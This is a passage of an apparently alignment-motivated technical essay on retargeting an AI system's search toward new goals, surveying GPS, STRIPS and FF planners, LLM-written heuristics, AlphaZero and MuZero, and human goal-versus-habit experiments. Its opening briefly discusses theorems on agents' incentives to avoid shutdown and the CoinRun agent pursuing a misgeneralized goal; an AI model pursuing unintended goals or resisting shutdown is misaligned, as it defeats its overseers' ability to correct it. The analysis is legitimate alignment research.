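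This partly answers the complaint that the earlier theorems ignore training. However, Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones, and they would like future work to relax this assumption. CoinRun suggests why the assumption matters. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end of the level, which was the wrong goal but a pattern carried over from training. An agent with randomly drawn rewards for unfamiliar states would have no reason to do that so consistently.

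*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the result replaces an idealized assumption about optimal policies with another about training-compatible goals. It also notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it is still an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Krakovna and Kramar's proof can't answer that question, because it assumes that the agent has learned a goal.

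## Programs built to take any goal as input

Since the 1950s, programmers have written search programs that take the goal as a separate input, so nobody has to guess whether these programs have one. They are evidence of whether one search works for many goals and how much people have to supply besides the goal, but not of what training produces inside a network.

### The General Problem Solver

An early example is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*. They wrote GPS to imitate students who thought aloud while solving logic problems. A problem for GPS consists of *objects* and *operators*, which turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them.

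GPS chooses its operators by *means-ends analysis*. It compares the current object with the goal object, finds a difference between them, and looks for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator can't be used yet, making it usable becomes a new goal. The paper's example is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so the parent has to reach a repair shop.

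One of the paper's logic problems starts with the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)". The goal is to turn it into "(Q or P) and R". GPS solves it in three steps:

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. GPS has a table showing which operators affect which differences, and the table lists swapping for differences of position. Swapping the two halves gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left half contains "if ... then" where the goal has "or". The first operator GPS tries doesn't accept "if ... then" formulas, so GPS would have to change the connective before using it. GPS rejects this subgoal because it is no easier than the original one. The next operator turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
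3. P and Q are in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them and reaches the goal.

The solution involves 16 goals and subgoals, and the same few methods handle all of them. GPS is therefore a working example of the recursion Wentworth expects in a general-purpose search.

GPS can also make an outline before it works out the details. In logic problems, it ignores the connectives and the order of the symbols, solves the simpler problem with its usual methods, and tries to expand this outline into a full proof. In the paper's example, it succeeds with the second outline after the first can't be expanded.

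Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS general because its problem-solving methods were separate from the subject matter, but they still had to set it up for each subject. For logic, they supplied 12 operators, six kinds of difference, a table connecting the two, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty. For trigonometry, they wrote new operators, dropped two kinds of difference, added tests to the table and adjusted the ranking. GPS could then prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. It had no trigonometric know-how, such as converting everything to sines and cosines. Newell, Shaw and Simon expected that, beyond a certain point, most of the program's heuristics would have to be for discovering special heuristics for each subject.

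Ernst and Newell (1969) studied the program's generality in their book *GPS* by applying a later version to eleven kinds of task. These included symbolic integration, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. People again had to describe each task in terms of objects, operators and differences, and that description can contain much of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, ranking the largest disc as the most difficult difference makes the program clear a path for that disc first, then for the next largest, which is how people learn to solve the puzzle.

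### One file for the world and another for the goal

Around 1969, researchers at Stanford Research Institute built a problem solver called STRIPS to control an experimental robot. Planning researchers still use its way of describing actions. A state of the world is a list of facts, and anything not on the list counts as false. Each action has *preconditions* that must be true before it can happen, an *add list* of facts that it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false.

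The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to write such descriptions, usually in two files. The domain file contains the possible actions and the kinds of facts that can be true. The task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The same planner can read any pair of files.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives an example with three toy blocks. C is on top of A, while A and B are on the table. Only one block can move at a time, and a block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it. The domain has three kinds of move, where x, y and z are different blocks:

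| Move | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from y to the table | x is clear, x is on y | x is on the table, y is clear | x is on y |
| x from the table to z | x is clear, x is on the table, z is clear | x is on z | x is on the table, z is clear |
| x from y to z | x is clear, x is on y, z is clear | x is on z, y is clear | x is on y, z is clear |

For three blocks, this gives 12 possible facts and 18 possible moves. In PDDL, the starting state and the goal look like this:

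```
(:init (on C A) (on A table) (on B table)
       (clear C) (clear B))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

The shortest plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

Suppose somebody changes `(on B C)` in the last line to `(on C A)`, so that the goal is a tower with C on A and A on B. C is already on A, but it has to come off before A can move. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, A onto B, and C back onto A. Getting this plan doesn't require changing the domain file or the planner's code.

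### Making a new heuristic for each goal

Shah objected that anyone who gives A\* a new goal must also give it a new heuristic. The FF planner computes the new heuristic itself. It estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring every action's delete list, which lists the facts the action makes false (Hoffmann and Nebel 2001, *The FF Planning System*). In this relaxed problem, facts never stop being true. After block B moves onto block C, for example, C still counts as clear, so it can move with B on top of it.

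To make the estimate, FF first works forward, finding every fact that one move could make true, then every fact that a further move could make true, and so on until it has all the goal facts. It then works backward from the goal, choosing moves that produce the required facts. The estimate is the number of moves it chooses.

With the original goal, B can move onto C immediately. A can move onto B only after C has come off A. FF therefore chooses three moves. With the second goal, FF needs only two, because "C is on A" is true at the start and stays true after C comes off:

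| Goal | Plan if nothing is deleted | Estimate | Real minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on B, B on C | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 | 3 |
| A on B, C on A | C to table, A onto B | 2 | 3 |

The second estimate is too low, which makes the search slightly harder. FF's basic search finds the nearest state with a lower estimate, goes there, and repeats. With the first goal, moving C to the table lowers the estimate from 3 to 2, moving B onto C lowers it to 1, and moving A onto B lowers it to 0. With the second goal, none of the three possible first moves lowers the estimate. FF has to search two moves ahead to find a state with a lower one, where C is on the table and A is on B.

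An earlier planner, HSP, also ignored deletions, but it estimated the number of steps to each goal separately and added the estimates. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example in which two goals share a first step and each then needs one more, for a total of three. HSP counts the shared step twice and gets four, while FF builds a single plan for both goals and gets three.

Hoffmann and Nebel proved that FF can calculate its estimate in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the *shortest* plan without deletions is NP-hard, so FF accepts any reasonable one, which means its estimate can also be too high.

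FF is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that a search can make useful heuristics for new goals. However, it makes them from the add lists in the domain file, which a person wrote. A network would need equivalent knowledge of what its actions do, in a form its search could simplify similarly.

### What the worst case implies

A planner that accepts every goal in its language may still be unable to reach some of them in a reasonable time. Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, with no limit on time. Each extra fact can double the number of possible states, and even the shortest plan may be extremely long.

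The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander found that only very severe restrictions make planning easy in every case, and considered the results discouraging for planners meant to work in any domain. One easy case is when no action has any preconditions, and Bylander thought this was the only one that means-ends analysis would solve easily. GPS could then apply any action immediately, so it would never need its chains of subgoals. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on Bylander's work.

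A slightly modified version of the blocks problem is also easy if the plan needn't be the shortest, because one can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. A programmer who knows this can write a fast program for any number of blocks, but a general planner starts without this knowledge and has to use search and heuristics instead.

Worst-case results don't show how hard typical problems are. Hoffmann and Nebel point out that in almost all the standard test domains of the time, some plan could in principle be found in polynomial time. They designed their planner, FF, to exploit the simple structure of such problems. They also developed it on eight familiar domains, including blocks and package delivery, which they acknowledge biased the design toward those domains. "General-purpose" can therefore only mean that a planner works well on many problems whose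 structure it can use.

### General planners in competition

Planning researchers have held competitions since 1998, when the first adopted PDDL as a common language. The 2000 competition had 12 fully automatic planners and 8 with hand-tailored guidance, according to Torralba and Croitoru's lecture slides, *Planning Systems and the IPC*. A fully automatic planner receives only the domain, the starting state and the goal. The others also use advice people write for each domain. In a block-stacking domain, for example, a person might add a rule against stacking anything on a tower that must be taken apart later.

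Automatic planners were improving quickly. Bacchus (2001), in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition*, reported that the 2000 entrants were orders of magnitude faster than planners from two years earlier. FF did best among the automatic planners. But the WITAS Project at Linköping University noted that only one automatic planner, System R, scaled consistently to problems with many blocks. It needed up to 1,000 seconds for 50 blocks.

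The 2002 competition provides a larger comparison. Long and Fox (2003), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, list how many problems each planner solved:

| Planner | Extra advice for each domain | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | No | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | No | 331 | 508 |
| FF | No | 237 | 284 |
| SHOP2 | Yes | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | Yes | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Yes | 610 | 610 |

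The success rates aren't directly comparable, because teams chose which categories to enter and the planners with advice received additional large problems. If anything, these differences make the advantage of advice look smaller than it was. However, FF, a general planner, also tried 76 of the problems intended for the planners with advice and solved 70.

TLPlan's makers say that, with enough advice, it can be orders of magnitude faster than planners without any. People have to write that advice, and Long and Fox couldn't find a useful way to measure the effort. One competitor said that its results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare. The competition's results therefore depended on the people who wrote the advice as well as on the programs.

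In one set of problems, satellites had to point at particular targets at the end of each plan, which was easy, but the organisers scored the plans by how much data the satellites collected along the way. FF produced short plans that pointed the satellites correctly and collected no data. The task file included the scoring rule, but FF searched only for a plan that met the listed goals, so the rule had no effect, like the objective line in Flint's square-root program.

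### Language models as heuristic writers

Language models can now help write advice. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models a PDDL domain file, two example tasks from that domain, and sample heuristics for two other domains, then asked for a heuristic in Python. For each of eight domains, they collected 25 candidates, kept the one that solved the most training tasks, and used it on 90 new tasks, which were generally much larger. In the blocks domain, for example, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the new ones had up to 488.

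All the planners in their comparison used the same basic search method, and the best heuristics came from the model DeepSeek R1:

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF's | Python | 243 |
| FF's | C++ | 295 |
| Separate costs added up, as in HSP | C++ | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks by statistical methods | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

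The model's heuristics made even the Python planner, a slow teaching program, competitive with optimised C++ planners. The experiments cost about $7 in total. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones could well do better.

The model's heuristics helped in a domain called Spanner, where a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners, and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. FF's heuristic ignores the facts that actions delete, so it treats a used spanner as still usable and one spanner as enough for all the nuts. The six general heuristics in the C++ planner each solved 30 of the 90 tasks, no more than the Python planner solved without a heuristic. DeepSeek R1's heuristic assigned a different spanner to each nut and solved 70.

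Specialised heuristics weren't always better. In the Floortile domain, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF's solved 10 in the same Python planner. In Sokoban, R1's solved 30 and FF's solved 31.

The new heuristics were specific to a domain but not to a single goal. DeepSeek R1's heuristic for blocks adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. It reads the desired positions from the task file and works for any arrangement of towers. This fits Wentworth's view that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the exact goal. But the goals within each domain were all of a similar type, so the experiment didn't test whether the heuristics would help with very different goals.

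A heuristic written by a language model can be wrong without making the final plan wrong, because it only affects which states the planner tries first, and the planner still checks that each action is possible. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) divides the work the same way for problems involving numbers, with the tasks written in the programming language Rust. In many cases, this method matched the best numeric planners. The 2026 work on evolved heuristics mentioned earlier uses language models to look for heuristics that work across domains, which would remove the need to write one for each.

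Other researchers use language models to translate problems from ordinary language into PDDL, which lets people state a goal without learning the notation. Corrêa and colleagues cite an extensive body of this work. Mistakes in translation are more serious than mistakes in a heuristic, because the planner has no other information about what the person wanted. If somebody asks for a tower of all three blocks with A on top, and the model writes only `(on A B)`, the planner can leave C on the table and correctly report that it achieved the goal it was given.

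### How much the description of the world contributes

Planners such as FF are optimizers under the 2019 definition, and users can retarget them by editing one line. It is less clear how much of their performance comes from the search, because both the search and FF's heuristic depend on someone describing the world correctly.

A single missing entry in the blocks domain can make the planner return an unworkable plan, even when the goal and the search code are both correct. Suppose the domain's author forgot to write that z stops being clear when x moves onto it from the table. For the first goal, the planner might return "B onto C, C to the table, A onto B". This plan satisfies the faulty description, but nobody could carry it out by moving one block at a time, because B would be on top of C when C had to move.

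The description also limits which goals a user can set. The planner can't accept "put the red blocks above the blue ones" until somebody adds facts about colour to the files. Language models can help with this work too. Corrêa and colleagues describe a method by Katz and others in which a model writes the code that defines each action and checks the goal, but people have to step in when that code is wrong.

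## AlphaZero and MuZero as test cases

FF can compute a heuristic for each new goal, but it needs a description of what every action does. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019) rely less on human input. AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and learns its heuristics by playing against itself, while MuZero also learns a substitute for the rules. Both are old by the standards of AI, but they are still useful test cases because their designers built the search as a separate part, so we can ask how changing the goal would affect each part.

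### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations through many short *simulations*, each of which usually adds one position.

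A simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score of a move a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

This formula comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which describes AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have already followed it, and N is the total of n over all the moves from that position. Q(a) is the average value found after the move, and starts at 0. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

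The network then evaluates the new position, and the search *backs up* this value by including it in the average, Q, of every move that led there.

Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. All values are from this player's point of view:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value of new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
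| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | 0 |

In the first simulation N is 0, so all the scores are 0, and the tie goes to the most probable move, A. The position after A is slightly bad, so Q(A) becomes −0.2. In the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10, which is less than B's 0.30. B leads to a good position, so Q(B) becomes 0.4 and the third simulation follows B again. That position is already in the tree, so the search continues to the opponent's most probable reply and evaluates the position after it. The new value is 0, which lowers Q(B) to 0.2.

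If the search stopped here, AlphaZero would play B, the move with the most visits, even though the network gave A twice the probability of B. In training, it runs 800 simulations per move.

The search also produces the network's training data. Training moves the network's values towards the actual results of games, and its probabilities towards each move's share of the visits. In this example, those shares are 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C. The network gradually learns to predict the search's results, so direct optimization provides the examples for amortized optimization.

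### What MuZero learns instead of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the game's rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognize and score a finished game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019), uses a learned model instead of the rules for all three. It turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a *hidden state*. From a hidden state and a possible action, the model predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. It also predicts a policy and a value for each hidden state, so the tree search can work much as it does in AlphaZero.

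MuZero trains its model by running it through five actions from a stretch of real play. Training compares the predicted policies with the search's visit counts, the predicted values with how the game went, and the predicted rewards with the real ones. Board games have no rewards along the way, so in those games the model learns to predict only policies and values. Training doesn't require a hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

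MuZero still relies on the real game for the legal moves in the current position and for the results. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and beat the previous best learning program on 42 of 57 Atari games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as DQN had. A model trained on play that never reaches a reward gives the search little information about where the rewards are.

### Which parts depend on the goal

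| Part | Does it depend on the goal? |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's rules for moving pieces | No |
| AlphaZero's rule for scoring a finished game | Yes, because it defines the goal |
| Search procedure | Mostly no, though in board games it assumes that the opponent has the opposite goal |
| Policy network | Yes, because it predicts which moves the search will favour |
| Value network | Yes, because it predicts the result |
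| MuZero's learned model | Partly, because it learns whatever helps to predict rewards, values and policies |

Changing AlphaZero's scoring rule alone would do little. None of the three simulations above reached the end of a game, so every value came from the network, as happens in nearly all simulations early in a real game. With a new scoring rule and the old network, AlphaZero would keep playing to win until its search could reach the end of the game.

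Both programs search, as the 2019 definition requires. AlphaZero also represents its objective explicitly, in the rule that scores finished games, though the learned values guide most of its search. MuZero is a less clear case because its search has no scoring rule in board games. It uses the network's estimate for a finished game, as it does for any other position. Hubinger and colleagues would probably still count MuZero, since they call TreeQN an optimizer by design, and TreeQN also searches with a learned model. The tree search doesn't make either program a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it, but the network inside might contain a search of its own.

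Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, with almost the same settings, so each finished player is good at only one game. Training for chess took 9 hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialized chips. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, though not of any single finished player.

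### Aiming a chess engine at pawns

The commenter who brought up Stockfish under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggested retargeting it to "maximize the max number of pawns you ever have". Taken literally, this goal doesn't test anything, because each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so the score is eight whatever moves are played.

A more useful version is to finish the game with as many of one's own pawns as possible, against an opponent who tries to minimize that number. This reverses some ordinary chess judgements. Promoting a pawn to a queen is usually excellent, but here it lowers the count by one. Getting checkmated early with all eight pawns on the board would be a perfect result.

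Silver and colleagues describe the parts of the 2016 version of Stockfish, which makes it possible to work out what would survive the change:

- The code for legal moves would still work. So would *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines of play that provably can't affect the choice of move. It works for any score that one player tries to raise and the other to lower.
- Some general tricks for ordering moves would also carry over, such as first trying moves that worked well elsewhere in the search.
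- The evaluation of positions would need new features and weights, because it rewards things like material and a safe king. Many rules for searching some moves less deeply also rely on the usual values of the pieces.
- The opening book would recommend moves chosen for a different purpose.
- The endgame tables would be useless, as the commenter expected. They list the best move for every position with up to six pieces, and some with seven, but the calculation works backwards from the scores of finished games, and those scores would change.

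For example, a table might recommend promoting White's last pawn because this wins, even though the new goal requires keeping it. Later versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network, but this doesn't solve the problem. As Ruoss and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Stockfish 16's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics.

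AlphaZero would be easier to convert. It has no opening book, endgame tables or handwritten evaluation, so developers would only need to change the scoring rule, adjust the scale of the values and retrain the network. Some of what the old network had learned, such as which pieces attack which squares, might speed up the training. But AlphaZero would still need to play many new games, perhaps millions, to become as good at keeping pawns as it had been at winning.

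### Whether general systems have to compete with specialized ones

One commenter in the 2022 discussion accepted that specialized programs would be much faster at their own tasks, but pointed out that they "won't be AGIs" (AI systems with general human-level abilities). On this view, the general systems pose most of the risk, so they are the ones developers need to retarget. Another commenter added that a system trained on varied enough data has to learn techniques that also work on somewhat different tasks, so it should be possible to retarget.

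The original commenter answered that a general system can be much better at some things than others. People are general, but they find it easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. They also make specialized tools for jobs they do badly. A general AI system could do the same, and training such tools is easier for goals it can measure than for human values. The commenter thought this would matter even if competition were only moderate. They expected a gap much larger than a factor of ten, more like the one between support vector machines (an older learning method) and modern training by gradient descent.

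AlphaZero provides some evidence for each side. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. A general method can therefore beat a program that experts have refined for one game over many years.

But AlphaZero's network had specialized in chess by then. A system that has just received a new goal is more like a general game-playing program, which takes the rules of an unfamiliar game and starts playing. The same paper called such programs "comparatively weak". This supports the commenter's worry about using a system immediately after changing its target, but it is much weaker evidence against changing the target if the system can practise first.

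### How much of the skill comes from search

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at Go. Its network had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so the network without search would almost never beat the full program. The network alone was still a strong player, rated only slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

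Search helped MuZero less in Atari games than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its Atari results levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and that it did well even with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those in training.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search by turning some of them off. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, the puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. In this table, 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is the score of the full program:

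| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, only one step of look-ahead in training | 46.7% |
| To calculate what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| In training and afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Turning search off afterwards made little difference in most of the tasks, but it made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. This is awkward for a definition based on search at runtime, because MuZero without search no longer runs the procedure that made it an optimizer by design, yet it would perform almost as well on most of these tasks.

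Chess programs can also be strong without a search program around the network. Ruoss and colleagues trained large transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate a strong chess engine that searches. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), these transformers reached grandmaster-level strength. The paper introduces a different network that also uses no external search and finds a famous long king march from a game by Nigel Short.

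These results show that a network can learn much of what search finds. They don't show that it could have learned to play so well without any search, because Ruoss and colleagues' training examples came from an engine that searches. "Without search" also means only that the software around the network doesn't search. A network may still look ahead internally, and a later section discusses evidence that one does. Developers couldn't make such a network try to keep its pawns just by editing a scoring rule. They would probably need new training examples from a player that already knew how to keep them.

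### Whether MuZero's model could serve a new goal

Even if developers gave MuZero correct rewards for a new goal, its search would have to consider actions that were rarely useful for the old goal, and its learned parts may be unreliable for those actions.

Hamrick and colleagues tested something similar by replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy to decide where to look. Performance fell sharply, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. In Sokoban, where the agent can take five actions, looking one step ahead at all five and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy network. This is probably because the value network makes large errors about actions that the policy seldom takes. A new goal might require those actions.

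The learned model has the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that it struggles to evaluate policies it has not seen. In normal use, MuZero's policy partly compensates by directing the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. If the goal changed, the policy would keep directing the search towards the old behaviour, and turning the policy off would expose the search to the model's errors.

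*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, training MuZero also trains its model to give the right values for the policy that produced the data. The model can still be wrong about other policies. In a completely won chess position, an extra pawn may not affect the result or the best move, so the model could omit it. A new scoring rule that counted pawns would then lack the information it needed. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because it uses the rules of chess to keep track of every piece.

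Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents on new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. More search helped slightly when the agents used their learned model and somewhat more when they used a perfect simulator, but they still did much worse than if they had trained on those mazes. This is only indirect evidence about retargeting, because the experiment changed the maze but not the goal, and all the agents had trained on a single task.

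### Training a system to accept many goals

Designers can make a learned system easier to retarget by varying the goal during training. A *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), takes the current state s and a goal g as inputs. For the delivery robot, V could be 10 minus the travel time in minutes from s to g. Changing g would update all the values at once, whereas editing the robot's stored table by hand took four changes.

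The same idea could work in chess. Developers could add an input to AlphaZero's network that specifies the goal, either "win" or "keep pawns", and train the network on games played for each goal. Changing that input and the scoring rule would then retarget the trained player.

Giving the network the goal as an input only helps with goals that the input can express, and the network's value estimates may be poor for goals unlike those in training. For example, a player trained to win and to keep pawns would not necessarily be good at keeping knights. Practising every goal separately would also take more games, though the network could reuse what it learns across similar goals.

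*Successor features* separate what a policy makes happen from how much those events are worth. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. For each policy π, the system learns ψ(π), the expected total of every feature when it follows π. If w is the list of weights, the value of the policy is

V(π) = w · ψ(π)

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. Say the robot has learned one trip from the dock to the clinic and another to the library, and loses 1 point per minute:

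| Trip | Clinic deliveries | Library deliveries | Minutes | Value if the clinic earns 10 | Value if the library earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the clinic | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| To the library | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

Changing two weights makes the robot choose the other trip, with no further learning. But if its owners want it to deliver to the hall, no choice of weights can express this, because hall deliveries aren't among the features. Adding that feature wouldn't be enough, since neither trip delivers to the hall and both would have a value of −2. Versions of the method that compare policies at every step can switch between them partway, but they still build on behaviour the system has already learned.

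Either method could give AlphaZero's search better estimates for a new goal. MuZero's model would also have to train on a range of goals, so that its hidden states keep the details each goal requires.

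## Evidence from human problem solving

AlphaZero needs millions of practice games for each new goal, but a person can often start on an unfamiliar task after a short explanation. Wentworth takes this as proof that general-purpose search is possible. His example is one of the people behind LessWrong, who mostly did decently at the one-off jobs listed earlier. If one brain can accept so many goals and find plans for them, some arrangement of neurons can do general-purpose search. This doesn't show that training will produce a similar arrangement in an artificial network.

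In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah asked whether anyone could retarget the search of an adult human, given excellent tools for reading and editing the brain. He expected not, because he thinks search plays only a minor part in what people do. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be "something quite different from a human". He wrote that most people mostly rely on stored answers and, when pressed, are unsure what to aim their search at. A person whose search had one fixed target would pursue that target and its subgoals single-mindedly.

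Nobody can edit a brain this way, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from experiments on whether people's actions depend on their current goals, how far ahead they look, and how they represent what they want.

### Telling goals from habits

A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because it has learned to press whenever it sees the lever, without expecting anything. Adams and Dickinson developed the *outcome-devaluation test* to distinguish the two. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then make the pellets unattractive, away from the lever, by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them feel sick after eating. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count the presses without delivering any more pellets.

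Without pellets, the rats can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less must therefore be combining what it already knows about the lever with the pellets' new value. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain that rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call the persistent pressing a *habit*.

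The same change is hard to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 with 31 participants, who pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits through extra training, including twice with the snack task. In another of their experiments, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist by pressing foot pedals, with either 6 or 99 training trials. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students, those who had trained longer were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed.

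Two later groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of longer training in the snack task. But most of their participants hardly adjusted to the devaluation, even after a single day of training. Both groups suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little. The participants might also still have wanted the snack, perhaps to take home.

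Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested this second explanation with money. Their 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, worth the same amount of money. After one or three days of training, a message announced that one of the two, such as gold, would now reduce their earnings. Both training groups then pressed much less for that picture. A statistical analysis put 71 of the 107 students in a group that clearly adjusted, including 40 of the 52 with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one. Students who adjusted less tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two outcomes, so some had probably misunderstood the message. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in the data from the two earlier groups.

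A single message can change what people do without any retraining. This is good evidence that people represent outcomes and act on how much they currently value them, but much weaker evidence that they search. To pass the test, a student only has to remember which key earns gold and that gold is now bad. A system using successor features, which store what each course of action leads to, would also pass by changing one weight. Devaluation also only removes a reason to act, and responding to that is easier than pursuing a new goal that needs a new plan.

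People can still have habits despite these results. When people have to respond very quickly, they make habitual responses that they avoid if they have more time. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition, and suggests that real habits may need weeks or months of it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that another test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, didn't detect habits any better.

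### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning requires looking two steps ahead. On each of 201 trials, 17 people first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while B did the opposite. Each screen offered a choice of two more symbols, either of which could earn money. The chances of this changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

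Suppose somebody chooses A, lands on the blue screen, which is unusual after A, and wins. A *model-free* learner, which repeats whatever led to a reward, becomes more likely to choose A again. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of where each choice leads. If the red screen is worth 0.5 and the win raises the value of the blue one from 0.5 to 0.6, the calculation is:

```
A:  0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
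B:  0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57
```

The model-based learner therefore switches to B, even though it just won after choosing A. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in people's choices. When they fitted a model that combined the two strategies, the median person's choices were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both model-based and model-free learning, in proportions that matched each person's choices. They had expected it to reflect only model-free learning. The result makes it less likely that the brain has a self-contained planner that somebody could find and edit separately, though such scans are too coarse to rule one out.

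Later research cast doubt on the 61% figure. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare gave participants more detailed instructions and found that the participants made mostly model-based choices. They also showed that when someone plans with a mistaken idea of the task, their choices can look like a mixture of the two strategies. Their earlier paper, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), showed that the opposite mistake is also possible, because small changes to the design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that is supposed to reveal planning.

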